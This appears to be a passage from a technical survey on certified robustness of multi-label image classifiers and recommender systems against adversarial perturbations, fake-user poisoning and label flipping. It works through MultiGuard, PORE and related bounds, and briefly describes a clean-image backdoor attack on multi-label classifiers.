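| Top-$k$ certificate for each label | 24.3% | 51.6% | 33.0% |
| MultiGuard without the joint bounds | 23.6% | 48.8% | 31.8% |
| MultiGuard | 31.3% | 66.4% | 42.6% |

With three output labels, a precision of 31.3% means that MultiGuard guarantees 0.94 true labels per image on average, compared with 0.73 for the top-$k$ certificate. The images contain an average of 2.5 objects, but objects of the same kind share one label, and the recall figures suggest that an image has only about 1.5 different labels on average. If so, even a perfect classifier would have a precision of only about 50%, rather than the 83% that 2.5 labels per image would allow, and MultiGuard's 31.3% is considerably closer to the maximum than the object count suggests.

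The second row shows that the joint bounds account for the whole improvement. Without them, MultiGuard did slightly worse than the top-$k$ certificate, probably because the top-$k$ certificate still limits the rivals jointly, while the reduced MultiGuard uses only separate bounds. The difference is small, and with 500 images it might not hold on another sample. Jia and colleagues removed both joint bounds at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes.

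MultiGuard also outperformed the top-$k$ certificate on MS-COCO and on NUS-WIDE, a collection of Flickr photographs with 81 possible labels. On both datasets, the base classifier predicted three labels per copy and MultiGuard output ten. A joint bound helps only for groups of more than $k'$ labels, here three, so the joint bound for true labels can help only if an image has at least four true labels. Images have an average of 2.9 true labels in MS-COCO and 2.4 in NUS-WIDE, so on most of them any gain from the joint bounds must come from the bound for the other labels.

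### Choosing k and k′

Increasing $k'$ improved precision, recall and F1 when there was no attack, but made all three fall faster as the perturbation grew. The improvement makes sense for images with several true labels. If a photograph shows a large dog and a small ball, a base classifier limited to one label might predict "dog" for every noisy copy, which leaves "ball" with a probability of zero. With two labels per copy, it can predict both. But each changed prediction can then also promote two wrong labels, as with poisoned base models. In the theorem, if the label probabilities stay the same, a larger $k'$ lowers the joint bound for the true labels and raises the joint bound for the others.

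Outputting more labels (a larger $k$) makes true labels harder to push out, as it does under poisoning. In the example with $a$ and $b$, at least one of them is guaranteed to remain under perturbations of up to 0.70σ if MultiGuard outputs one label, 0.94σ if it outputs two and 1.09σ if it outputs three. However, the certified precision from that one label drops from 100% to 50% and then 33%. As in the example, a larger $k$ increased certified recall in the experiments and lowered precision on clean images, but precision then fell more slowly as the perturbation grew.

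More noise makes a perturbation of a given size smaller relative to the noise, but it leads the base classifier to make more mistakes even without an attack.

### Work since MultiGuard

Little work on certified multi-label classification has followed MultiGuard. Jacob and colleagues still described research in the area as limited in 2025, and no published paper appears to tighten MultiGuard's theorem.

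*Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses MultiGuard to certify the detection of hidden marks in AI-generated images. Each mark is a string of 30 bits, and the detector accepts an image if at least 83% of the bits it reads, or 25 of them, are correct. The paper treats each bit position as a label that is present if the bit is 1. Since the number of output labels is fixed, each missing 1 also puts a 1 in a wrong position, which makes two bits wrong. If a mark has 15 ones and the detector outputs 15, guaranteed detection requires a certified overlap of at least 13.

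An attacker might also want to forge a watermark on an ordinary photograph. To rule this out, Jiang and colleagues need an upper limit on the overlap between the output and the true labels. They get it by swapping the roles of the true labels and the others. MultiGuard then guarantees a minimum number of wrong positions in the output, so only the remaining positions can be correct.

They compared this with certifying each bit separately and with a third method, which takes the median share of correct bits across the noisy copies. An attack can move this median only as far as a certain percentile of the clean scores. For example, if the perturbation equals one noise standard deviation, the median after the attack is at least roughly the 16th percentile before it. The third method gave the best guarantees against both removal and forgery, which Jiang and colleagues think is because it accounts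 for correlations between bits.

The result is little evidence of what MultiGuard's joint bounds can do, because the experiments set $k'$ and $k$ equal to the number of ones in the mark. No group in the theorem can then have more than $k'$ labels, so the joint bounds could hardly improve on the separate ones. An ordinary multi-label classifier also can't smooth the score as a watermark detector can. The detector has the correct mark and can score each noisy copy against it, but the classifier has to predict the correct labels without being given them.

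An older method, *Center Smoothing* (2021), doesn't need the correct answer. It looks for the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs for the noisy copies, returns its centre, and bounds how far an attack can move the centre. Schuchardt and colleagues point out that if distance is the number of predictions that differ, this bound limits how many predictions can change at once. For a label set, that would be a guarantee about the overlap with the clean prediction, not with the true labels.

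MultiGuard could also improve by using more information about the base classifier, which Jia and colleagues suggest as future work. Its theorem uses only the label probabilities, so it has to allow for base classifiers that change their answer abruptly at the worst possible boundary. For single-label classifiers, *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also uses a limit on how quickly the base classifier's output can change with its input. Nobody appears to have extended this idea to groups of labels.

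The certificate takes a lot of computation. By default, MultiGuard runs the base classifier 1,000 times for each image, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) still lists the large number of noisy copies as one of the two main limitations of randomised smoothing.

The group version of the Neyman-Pearson lemma needs only two probability distributions, one before the attack and one after, and a limit on how many labels the base model can predict at once, so it doesn't depend on Gaussian noise or on images. In PORE, Jia and colleagues use the same kind of lemma for poisoned data, with random subsets of the training data in place of noisy images.

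## Joint bounds when training data are poisoned: PORE

A recommender system learns from the ratings of all its users to suggest items, such as films or products, that each user will probably like. Because anyone can register an account, an attacker can create fake users and choose their ratings so that genuine users get worse suggestions.

Jia and colleagues published PORE in 2023 and describe it as the first recommender system with a proven guarantee against poisoning attacks. For each genuine user, it guarantees that at least $r$ of that user's true items stay in the recommended list, no matter what ratings up to $e$ fake users give.

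PORE's problem is close to that of label sets. A genuine user corresponds to a test image, an item to a label, and a fake user to an inserted training example. The true items are the ones the user wants, which in experiments are items whose ratings the researchers hid during training. The main difference is that the user is also part of the training data, while a test image isn't, and this changes the numbers considerably.

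### From ratings to a list

PORE keeps the ratings in a table with one row per user and one column per item, and makes its recommendations in four steps:

1. It picks $s$ of the $n$ users at random, without repeats, and trains a base recommender on their rows alone. Any training algorithm will do.
2. The base recommender suggests $k'$ items to each of those $s$ users. It suggests nothing to anyone else, because many recommenders can only serve users they saw in training.
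3. PORE repeats this for $T$ random samples and counts how many base recommenders suggested each item to each user.
4. Each user gets the $k$ items with the most votes.

The paper uses $N'$ and $N$ for $k'$ and $k$. The item probability, which replaces the label probability, is the share of all possible base recommenders that suggest a given item to a given user. Each user appears in only $s/n$ of the samples, so no item probability can exceed $s/n$.

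Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly. With 943 users and samples of 200, there are more than $10^{200}$ possible samples. PORE therefore estimates them from the $T$ base recommenders it trains, using the Clopper-Pearson method, which dates from 1934. Suppose $T_i$ of the $T$ base recommenders suggested item $i$. The lower bound is the probability at which a count of $T_i$ or more would occur with only some small chance $\beta$, and the upper bound is the one at which a count of $T_i$ or less would. In formulas,

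$$\underline{p}_i = \text{Beta}(\beta;\ T_i,\ T-T_i+1), \qquad \overline{p}_i = \text{Beta}(1-\beta;\ T_i+1,\ T-T_i),$$

where $\text{Beta}(x; a, b)$ is the $x$-quantile of a beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$. (The paper prints the same two parameters for both bounds, which is probably a misprint, since it leaves the upper bound undefined for an item with no votes.)

Each bound can be wrong with probability $\beta$, and there is one bound for every pair of user and item. To limit the chance that any of them is wrong, the Bonferroni correction sets $\beta$ to the total error probability that the defender accepts, $\alpha$, divided by the number of bounds. For 943 users, 1,682 items and $\alpha = 0.001$, $\beta$ is about $6 \times 10^{-10}$, and all the certificates are correct together with a probability of at least 99.9%.

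Such a strict requirement means the proof needs a large number $T$ of base recommenders, although a small number is enough to make good recommendations. If 6% of 100,000 base recommenders suggest an item, the lower bound on its probability is about 0.056. If 6% of 1,000 do, it is only about 0.025.

### Votes that fake users add

The theorem follows from counting samples. Before the attack there are $\binom{n}{s}$ of them. After $e$ fake users join, every one of those samples can still occur, and it still produces the same base recommender because it contains the same ratings. The attack only adds new samples, each with at least one fake user in it. Among these, only the samples that also include the user in question can affect that user's list, and their number is

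$$\binom{n+e-1}{s-1} - \binom{n-1}{s-1}.$$

The first term counts all samples that include the user after the attack, and the second counts those without a fake user. Dividing by the original number of samples puts the result on the same scale as the clean item probabilities:

$$\sigma = \frac{\binom{n+e-1}{s-1} - \binom{n-1}{s-1}}{\binom{n}{s}} = \frac{s}{n+e}\cdot\frac{\binom{n+e}{s}}{\binom{n}{s}} - \frac{s}{n}.$$

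The paper uses the right-hand form. In both forms, $\sigma$ is the extra vote share that samples with fake users can supply. It is measured relative to the original number of samples, so it can be larger than 1.

In the worst case, the attacker decides what every new sample recommends. A single other item can then gain at most $\sigma$. A group of $v$ other items can gain at most $k'\sigma$ between them, since each base recommender names only $k'$ items, and the weakest item in the group can't have more than the average. Together with the ranking condition, this certifies an overlap of $r$ if

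$$\underline{p}_r > \min\left\{\overline{q} + \sigma,\ \min_{1 \le v \le k-r+1} \frac{B_v + k'\sigma}{v}\right\}.$$

Here $\underline{p}_r$ is the lower bound for the $r$-th strongest true item, and $\overline{q}$ is the upper bound for the $(k-r+1)$-th strongest other item. $B_v$ is the sum of the upper bounds for the $v$ weakest of the $k-r+1$ strongest other items. The formula leaves out rounding terms of order $1/\binom{n}{s}$. PORE uses binary search to find the largest $r$ that satisfies the formula.

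Jia and colleagues prove the theorem with the group version of the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which they also used in MultiGuard. Here all the clean samples are equally likely, so the lemma gives the same result as the simple count.

Like MultiGuard, PORE limits $B_v$ to $k'$ minus the sum of the lower bounds for all the true items. Replacing $k'$ with $k's/n$ would give a tighter bound that is still valid, because the user appears in only $s/n$ of the samples.

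MultiGuard's theorem also has a joint bound for the true labels. PORE's has none, and Jia and colleagues note that one wouldn't help. An attack that corrupts existing models takes votes away, so the attacker has to choose which true labels lose them. Fake users take no votes away from true items. At worst, none of the new samples recommend a true item, and this can happen to all true items at once. Averaging over a group can't improve on that, since the average never exceeds the strongest item in the group.

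The theorem appears to be tight, apart from ties and rounding, when the item probabilities are known exactly, although the paper doesn't claim this. The attacker can spread the new votes over the $k-r+1$ strongest other items, starting with the weakest of them, until these items are level. The level they reach is exactly the right-hand side of the condition. A better guarantee would therefore have to use information about how the base recommenders learn, or limit what a fake user can do.

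### Worked numbers for MovieLens-100k

MovieLens-100k is a standard dataset of about 100,000 film ratings from 943 users. Jia and colleagues sample 200 users by default, with $k' = 1$ and $k = 10$, so no item probability can exceed $200/943$, or about 0.212. The last column of the table shows each item's share of $\sigma$ if the attacker has to raise ten other films equally.

| Fake users | $\sigma$ | $\sigma/10$ |
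|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.057 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 0.129 | 0.013 |
| 3 | 0.219 | 0.022 |
| 5 | 0.480 | 0.048 |
| 10 | 2.029 | 0.203 |
| 11 | 2.620 | 0.262 |

The separate bound requires a true film to lead a rival by more than $\sigma$. With three fake users, $\sigma$ is 0.219, but no film can have more than 0.212. The bound therefore certifies nothing with three or more fake users, even if every base recommender agrees.

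The joint bound can still guarantee a true film in the list when the separate bound cannot. Suppose a user's strongest true film has a probability of 0.06, and the ten strongest other films have 0.015 each. To remove every true film from the list, the attacker has to lift all ten of those films to 0.06. Four fake users can lift them only to about 0.048, while five can lift them to 0.063, so the list keeps at least one true film against up to four fake users. The separate bound fails in this example with just one fake user, since $0.015 + 0.057$ is more than 0.06.

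With these settings, PORE can certify a film against at most ten fake users, and only if every base recommender suggests it. With eleven fake users, even such a film could lose its place, because fewer than one in eleven of the samples that include the user are free of fake users. That threshold is one in $k + 1$ because the attacker needs as many corrupted votes for each of the ten rivals as the true film has clean ones. For MovieLens-1M, with 6,040 users and samples of 500, the same calculation gives a limit of 27.

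A larger $k'$ lowers the limit. If each base recommender for MovieLens-100k suggested five films instead of one, a corrupted recommender could promote five competing films at once, and the limit would drop from ten fake users to four.

### Experiments

Jia and colleagues tested PORE on three MovieLens datasets, mainly the two smaller ones. They trained on 75% of each user's ratings and treated the films rated in the other 25% as the true items. The base algorithms were Item-based Recommendation (IR), which suggests films similar to those the user rated highly, and Bayesian Personalized Ranking (BPR), which learns to rank films for each user.

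Without an attack, the ensembles recommended about as well as a single system trained on everyone's ratings:

| Data | Algorithm | Precision, single system | Precision, PORE | Recall, single system | Recall, PORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100k | IR | 33.1% | 33.3% | 17.6% | 17.8% |
| MovieLens-100k | BPR | 35.0% | 35.2% | 18.2% | 17.3% |
| MovieLens-1M | IR | 27.0% | 26.3% | 10.4% | 10.4% |
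| MovieLens-1M | BPR | 32.4% | 36.3% | 11.8% | 11.9% |

The image classifiers, by contrast, lost a lot of accuracy when the data were split. The figures here are for samples of 300 and 1,000 users, but the certificates use smaller samples by default, of 200 and 500. With samples of 300, the limit for MovieLens-100k would be six fake users instead of ten. Jia and colleagues report that accuracy without an attack hardly depends on the sample size, so the mismatch probably has little effect on the comparison.

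Recall looks low partly because the lists are short. The average MovieLens-100k user rated 106 films, so about 26 are in the test set, and a list of ten can contain at most ten of them.

The experiments also confirmed the tradeoffs in the formula. Larger samples gave better certified results against very few fake users but worse ones against many, because a large sample is more likely to contain a fake user. A larger $k'$ had the same effect. A larger $k$ raised certified recall and lowered precision without an attack, but it also made certified precision fall more slowly as the number of fake users grew.

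PORE did much better than a baseline that applies the bagging certificate to each item separately. On MovieLens-10M, which has about ten million ratings, the baseline's certified precision and recall fell to zero with a single fake user. Jia and colleagues attribute PORE's advantage to considering several items jointly.

That can be only part of the explanation. For inserted examples, the bagging certificate from Jia and colleagues requires a lead of more than

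$$\left(1 + \frac{e}{n}\right)^s - 1,$$

which is always at least $s/n$, even for one fake user. Since no item probability exceeds $s/n$, the baseline has to fall to zero at one fake user on any data set. On MovieLens-100k it would need a lead of 0.236, when the largest possible is 0.212. PORE's own separate bound needs only 0.057, because it takes into account that a corrupted base recommender affects a user's list only if that user is in its sample. Some of the improvement must therefore come from this correction, and a fairer test of the joint bound would compare PORE with and without it. MultiGuard's experiments included such a comparison, but PORE's did not.

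### What PORE leaves out

PORE needs a set of clean ratings. Jia and colleagues suggest that these could be a sample from the clean data distribution, but a company whose system already contains fake accounts may not have such a sample. The proof also doesn't cover an attacker who takes over a genuine account and changes its ratings.

The default of 100,000 base recommenders is practical for IR, which trains quickly. For MovieLens-10M, Jia and colleagues trained only 1,000, because each took longer to train.

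The guarantee also does little to limit an attacker who wants to promote one particular film. A list can keep nine of its ten original films and still have the attacker's film in tenth place. The attacker can use all of $\sigma$ on that one film, so the joint bound gives no protection. With three fake users and samples of 200, $\sigma$ is larger than any film's probability, so PORE can't rule out that the promoted film appears in every user's list. Jia and colleagues leave to future work a bound on the number of users who would see it.

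The certified averages assume the worst attack for each user separately, although an attacker has to use the same fake accounts against everyone. Accounting for a shared budget across test inputs gave some improvement for voting ensembles on image data, but it wouldn't improve the averages here. The number of fake users alone determines what share of the samples they corrupt, and a corrupted base recommender can make a different bad suggestion to each user. If the attacker fully controls those recommenders, the worst case for every user can happen at once.

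### Fake users who rate only a few items

PORE's threat model allows a fake user to rate every item. In MovieLens-100k, one such account would add 1,682 ratings, equal to 1.7% of all genuine ratings, and would be easy to spot. Jia and colleagues therefore suggest limiting the number of ratings per fake user to get better guarantees.

Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Node-aware Bi-smoothing*, did this. They treat users and items as points in a network and ratings as links between them, and describe a recommender as a classifier that predicts $k$ labels for each user. Instead of drawing a fixed number of users, their method deletes each user at random with probability $a$, and each rating of the remaining users with probability $b$. If every fake user gives at most $t$ ratings, all $e$ of them disappear from a random copy of the data with probability

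$$\hat{p} = \left(a + (1-a)\,b^t\right)^e.$$

A fake user disappears either because the method deletes the user or because it happens to delete all of the user's ratings. For example, let $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.8$. Ten fake users with ten ratings each disappear with a probability of 0.39, compared with 0.35 if they can rate as much as they like. The rest of the proof follows PORE, including the joint bound over groups of other items. The certificate for an overlap of $r$ requires

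$$\hat{p}\,\underline{p}_r > \min_{1 \le v \le k-r+1} \frac{B_v + k'(1-\hat{p})(1-p_0)}{v},$$

where $p_0$ is the probability that the method deletes the user who is to get the recommendations.

Lai and colleagues show that $\hat{p}$, or its counterpart, must be more than one half for a single-label classifier. This requirement doesn't apply to a list of ten items, for the same reason that PORE could still certify a film when only about one relevant sample in eleven was clean.

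They also reran PORE on MovieLens-100k, using 85% of the ratings for training and lists of ten films. They report the certified results as numbers, while the original paper shows them mostly as curves. In their own method, each fake user gives at most ten ratings.

| Fake users | Certified precision, PORE | Certified precision, Lai and colleagues | Certified recall, PORE | Certified recall, Lai and colleagues |
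|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.3% | 20.9% | 17.0% | 17.4% |
| 3 | 5.6% | 8.1% | 5.0% | 7.4% |
| 5 | 3.8% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 1.5% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

Precision without an attack is lower than in the original paper because the test set contains fewer films per user. Without an attack, PORE recommends two true films per user on average, but guarantees only 0.56 against three fake users and 0.15 against ten. The 0.15 figure almost certainly comes from samples smaller than 200, since with samples of 200 a film needs nearly all possible votes for its recommendation to be guaranteed against ten fake users.

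The newer method guarantees more than PORE in every row, but against a weaker attacker. The limit of ten ratings is also rather strict, because the average genuine user has given 106 and an attacker could rate far more than ten films without standing out. The newer method's advantage would presumably shrink with a more realistic limit.

### Direct work on multi-label classifiers

Node-aware bi-smoothing seems to be the only successor to PORE, and it doesn't fill the gap for general multi-label classifiers. Recent certificates for poisoned data still cover one class at a time. Mohgaonkar and colleagues (2026) calculate how many training labels an attacker must change to put each rival class ahead of the original prediction, then take the smallest number. Scholten and Günnemann's method outputs sets of classes, but it also certifies each class separately.

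However, PORE's argument applies to multi-label classifiers with only small changes. The adaptation below was derived for this report and doesn't come from any of the papers.

### Adapting the bound to images

A defender trains each base classifier on $s$ random images out of $n$, and each votes for $k'$ labels. A test image isn't part of the training data, so every base classifier votes on it, including all the corrupted ones. The factor $s/n$ therefore disappears from PORE's formula, and label probabilities can be as high as 1. For $e$ inserted images, the extra vote share becomes

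$$\sigma = \frac{\binom{n+e}{s}}{\binom{n}{s}} - 1,$$

and the rest of PORE's condition stays the same. VOC 2007 has 5,011 training images. With samples of 50 and ten inserted images, $\sigma$ is about 0.105.

Deleted and modified images need a second quantity, because they also remove votes. Suppose the attacker deletes $e_-$ images and inserts $e_+$, with a modified image counting as one of each. The true labels can then lose a vote share of at most

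$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-e_-}{s}}{\binom{n}{s}},$$

since this is the share of the original samples that contained a deleted image. The other labels can gain at most

$$\gamma = \frac{\binom{n-e_-+e_+}{s} - \binom{n-e_-}{s}}{\binom{n}{s}},$$

which counts the samples with an inserted image. Joint bounds can now help on both sides, as they do for a partition ensemble. With $d$ true labels, the ensemble keeps at least $r$ of them if

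$$\max\left\{\underline{p}_r - \lambda,\ \max_{1 \le u \le d-r+1} \frac{A_u - k'\lambda}{u}\right\} > \min\left\{\overline{q} + \gamma,\ \min_{1 \le v \le k-r+1} \frac{B_v + k'\gamma}{v}\right\},$$

where $A_u$ is the sum of the lower bounds for the true labels ranked $r$ to $r+u-1$. For insertions alone, $\lambda$ is 0 and $\gamma$ equals $\sigma$. For deletions alone, $\gamma$ is 0. If the attacker may mix insertions and deletions, the condition has to hold for every mix within the budget.

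The earlier partition-ensemble example illustrates this. The true labels $a$ and $b$ have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.30, and the other labels $w$, $x$, $y$ and $z$ have 0.08, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02. Each base classifier votes for one label, and the ensemble outputs three. The table gives the largest number of changed images at which the certified overlap is still two, and the largest at which it is still one. These values are for $n = 5{,}011$ and $s = 50$ and assume that the defender knows the label probabilities exactly.

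| Attack | Overlap of 2, separate | Overlap of 2, joint | Overlap of 1, separate | Overlap of 1, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert images | 21 | 37 | 37 | 84 |
| Delete images | 27 | 27 | 61 | 125 |
| Modify images | 12 | 16 | 25 | 52 |

Deletion is the weakest of the three attacks on a single-label classifier, but with the joint bound it is stronger than insertion for an overlap of two. To push out one true label, an attacker who inserts images has to raise two other labels and split the new votes between them, while one who deletes images only has to lower $b$. For an overlap of one, the attacker who deletes images has to lower both $a$ and $b$, and deletion is again the weakest attack.

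The deletion row also covers a case that PORE leaves out, in which the defender's training data already contain inserted images. Deleting those images would give the clean data, so the same condition applies with the current output in place of the true labels. It then bounds how many of the current labels the ensemble would also have predicted if trained on the clean data.

Partitioning the same 5,011 images into 100 parts also gives each base classifier about 50 images. With the same vote shares, the partition certifies an overlap of two against 15 insertions or deletions and an overlap of one against 41. Random samples do much better because several poisoned images often fall into the same sample, so 84 insertions corrupt only about 57% of the possible base classifiers. In a partition, the attacker can place every poisoned image in a different part, so 84 insertions can corrupt 84 of the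 100 models.

However, the partition needs only 100 models and gives exact vote counts. If a defender trains 1,000 base classifiers on random samples and wants a 99.9% chance that every bound is correct across the 4,952 test images and 20 labels, an observed share of 0.30 gives a lower bound of about 0.22. This lower bound and the higher bounds for the other labels together cut the limit of 37 inserted images roughly in half.

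A bigger problem is that a classifier may not learn anything useful from 50 photographs. With 20 classes and about 1.5 different labels per image, each label would appear fewer than four times in an average sample. Levine and Feizi's base models for CIFAR-10, each trained on 200 images, were right 35% of the time with only ten classes. The probabilities of 0.50 and 0.30 in the example may therefore be far too optimistic for classifiers trained from scratch.

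Larger samples would make the classifiers more accurate but much easier to corrupt. With 500 images per sample, inserting one image gives a $\sigma$ of 0.111, slightly more than inserting ten images gives with 50 per sample.

Starting from a pretrained model is probably more promising. Jia and colleagues found that this significantly improved certified accuracy in their single-label experiments with bagging. But the defender would then have to trust the data used to train the pretrained model.

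## What the attacker may change: whole examples, single labels or the test input

The bounds for partition ensembles and random samples hold for a given number of poisoned examples, whatever the attacker does to each one. Some attackers have less access. Companies often pay outside firms to label their images, and a dishonest worker at such a firm can falsify the labels but can't change the images. Other attackers can alter both the training examples and the photograph that the trained classifier receives.

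### Counting examples or counting flips

A single-label training image has one label to falsify, while a multi-label one has a yes/no entry for every possible label, or 80 entries per image in MS COCO. The attacker's budget can therefore limit either the number of images changed or the number of entries flipped.

Ten label flips affect at most ten images, so a certificate against ten modified images also covers any ten label flips. But a certificate against 79 label flips doesn't cover an attacker who flips all 80 labels of a single COCO image, and no certificate against label flips covers changes to the pixels.

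The two budgets also have different effects on a label set. Suppose each part of a partition ensemble has a separate yes/no classifier for every label. One poisoned image can change all the predictions from its part and so take a vote from every true label, while one false "dog" entry can change only that part's prediction for "dog". An attacker can therefore take up to ten votes from each true label with ten images, but at most ten votes in total with ten flips. This assumes the defender assigns images to parts by their pixels alone, as Levine and Feizi do, so that a flip can't move an image to another part.

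### False labels on real photographs

*Clean-image Backdoor* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023) showed that false labels alone can plant a backdoor in a multi-label classifier. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Here the trigger is a combination of ordinary objects, such as a pedestrian, a car and a traffic light, rather than the usual small pattern that the attacker adds to an image. When a photograph contains that combination, the classifier leaves out a label, adds a wrong one or replaces one label with another.

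The attack exploits the fact that labels occur together. A classifier that learns real relationships between labels can also learn false ones. AI Singapore's *Clean-image Backdoor*, a plain-language account of the study, gives traffic lights and cars as an example of a real relationship.

Chen and colleagues tested two kinds of network on three collections of photographs. ML-Decoder uses attention to find the features of each label, and ML-GCN uses a graph of how labels are related. The false labels affected 5% of the training images in the two VOC collections and 1.5% in COCO. The table covers attacks that make one label disappear.

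| Data | Network | Error rate without an attack | Success rate of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC 2007 | ML-Decoder | 9.4% | 88.1% |
| VOC 2007 | ML-GCN | 23.6% | 93.8% |
| VOC 2012 | ML-Decoder | 10.4% | 85.5% |
| VOC 2012 | ML-GCN | 27.8% | 85.0% |
| MS COCO | ML-Decoder | 9.6% | 89.1% |
| MS COCO | ML-GCN | 36.6% | 96.1% |

The success rates cover only photographs that a cleanly trained classifier gets right. The highest rate at any point during training was 98.2%. Mean average precision on clean test images fell by only 0.3 to 1.5 points, too little for a routine accuracy check to reveal the attack. The two networks were about equally vulnerable on VOC 2012, although Chen and colleagues suspect that the graph makes ML-GCN more vulnerable.

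Existing defences helped little. After further training on 5,000 correctly labelled images, the attack still succeeded 65% of the time. Transforming the input images lowered its success rate from 90% to 38%, but also lowered mean average precision from 90% to 70%. *Defending against Clean-Image Backdoor Attack in Multi-Label Classification* (2024) proposes an empirical defence based on how a network's weights converge during training, but this defence gives no certificate.

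*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) points out that the 2023 attack works only on photographs that naturally contain the right objects, so the attacker can't trigger it at will. Because of this limitation, an ordinary poisoning certificate for such a photograph covers the attack, even though it is called a backdoor. The certificate would have to allow for many label flips, however. Making one label disappear takes one flip per falsified image, so falsifying 1.5% of COCO's roughly 80,000 training images takes about 1,200 flips.

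### A shared budget for separate labels

If each label has its own classifier, an attacker with a limited number of flips must use separate flips for each label they attack. The following bound relies on this and doesn't come from a published paper.

The defender first learns features (numerical descriptions of the images) without using labels. The defender then trains a separate yes/no classifier, called a head, for each label on these fixed features, using only that label's entries. The output contains every label whose head predicts yes.

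Suppose a certificate proves that true label $i$ stays in the output under any $b_i$ flips of its own entries. Removing it then takes at least $b_i + 1$ flips. Each flip affects only one head, so the costs of removing several labels add up. To push the overlap below $r$, the attacker must remove $d - r + 1$ of the $d$ true labels, and the cheapest choice is the ones with the smallest budgets. With the budgets sorted as $b_{(1)} \le b_{(2)} \le \dots$, at least $r$ true labels therefore survive $f$ flips whenever

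$$f < \sum_{i=1}^{d-r+1} \left(b_{(i)} + 1\right).$$

For example, suppose four true labels have budgets of 2, 4, 7 and 12, so that removing them takes 3, 5, 8 and 13 flips respectively. An attacker with ten flips can remove any one of the first three, so counting each label separately guarantees only the fourth. But removing the first two together takes eight flips, and removing the third as well would take 16, so at least two labels always remain.

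| True labels guaranteed to remain | Largest number of flips, separate | Largest number of flips, shared |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 | 15 |
| 1 | 12 | 28 |

If the budgets $b_i$ are exact, the shared bound is also exact, because an attacker with enough flips for several labels can remove all of them.

Flips that add wrong labels count against the same budget as flips that remove true ones. Suppose that two absent labels would take 5 and 10 flips to enter the output, and all others would take more than 10. If additions and removals are counted separately, ten flips can add both labels and remove three true ones, which gives a certified precision of 1/3. With a shared budget, the worst the attacker can do to precision is add one wrong label and remove one true label, which leaves three correct labels out of four.

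A defender can also limit both the number of images and the flips per image. If the attacker may falsify $e$ images with at most $t$ flips each, each label is flipped at most $e$ times, and there are at most $et$ flips in total. In the example, two true labels remain if the attacker falsifies ten images with one flip each. With two flips each, the attacker has 20 flips and can remove the three labels that need the fewest, using 16. The fourth needs 13 flips, but ten images allow at most ten flips of any one label. One label therefore remains, as with separate counting.

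The addition is valid only if the heads are separate. If they share a network that learns from all the labels, a false "car" entry can also weaken "traffic light", so one flip counts against both labels. In the worst case, every flip counts fully against all four labels, and ten flips again leave only one guaranteed. Even that guarantee requires each $b_i$ to cover flips of every label's entries, not just those of label $i$. The same applies to networks such as ML-GCN, which use relationships between labels to make predictions.

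Separate heads reduce accuracy. According to Chen and colleagues, early methods that treated each label as an independent task performed worse because they ignored the relationships between labels. Separate heads also don't prevent the clean-image attack. A photograph's features can show cars and pedestrians as well as traffic lights, so the "traffic light" head could still learn the false exception from its own entries.

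The bound also doesn't apply directly to a classifier that outputs the $k$ highest-scoring labels, because an attacker can remove a true label from the output by flipping the entries of competing labels.

In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) look for the smallest number of label flips after which some linear classifier fits all the training labels and gives the test input the attacker's chosen label. This problem is NP-complete, so they split the training data into small sets, solve the problem for each set and add the results. The sum is a lower bound on the number of flips needed, since a classifier that fits all the data also fits every set.

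In one case, two false labels among thousands were enough to change the prediction for a handwritten 0 to a 4. This suggests that large budgets $b_i$ may be hard to achieve. However, the result allows for any linear classifier that fits the data, and a defender can choose a training method that gives each label less influence.

### How many flips one label survives

The shared bound requires a budget for every label, which certificates for single-label classifiers can provide. None of the certificates described here certifies a label set, but each head makes a yes/no prediction, and these certificates work best on two-class problems.

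Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, published the earliest of them. They apply the idea of noisy copies to the training labels instead of the test image. In principle, the defender would flip each training label with probability $q$, train a classifier, repeat this many times and output the majority answer. If a share $p$ of the classifiers agree with the majority, the answer survives $b$ flips for

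$$b \le \frac{\log\left(4p(1-p)\right)}{2(1-2q)\log\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)}.$$

This formula is useful only when nearly all the classifiers agree. With $q = 0.1$ and 99.9% agreement, it certifies one flip. Certifying ten flips would require a disagreement of at most about $10^{-16}$, which is too small to establish by training classifiers and counting.

Rosenfeld and colleagues calculate a bound on the disagreement instead of counting it. They fit a linear classifier to fixed features by least squares, so its score for a test image is a weighted sum of the training labels. They can then bound the disagreement with a Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how far a sum of random terms can stray. The defender trains only one classifier, and the certificate has no chance of error.

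On CIFAR-10, predictions for half of the test images were correct and certified against up to 175 flips, or 0.35% of the training labels. Dogfish, a set of 1,800 training images of dogs and fish, is closer to a single label head. A simple attack with at most 23 flips could change more than 99% of an undefended model's test predictions, while the smoothed classifier kept a certified accuracy of 81.3%. The method would suit multi-label data well because the weights in the sum depend only on the features, so with the same regularisation the defender could compute them once and use them for every label.

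Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, calculate the exact number of label flips for very wide neural networks. They start from a known result that an infinitely wide network trained with a certain loss function makes the same predictions as a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier. The support vector machine compares inputs using the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much training on one input changes the network's output for another.

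The attacker's problem is easier to write down when only labels can change. The attacker chooses the false labels and the defender then trains on them, so one optimisation contains another. For a support vector machine, the result of training can be described by equations and inequalities. Adding these as constraints gives a single integer programme, whose solution is the worst possible set of labels for a test input.

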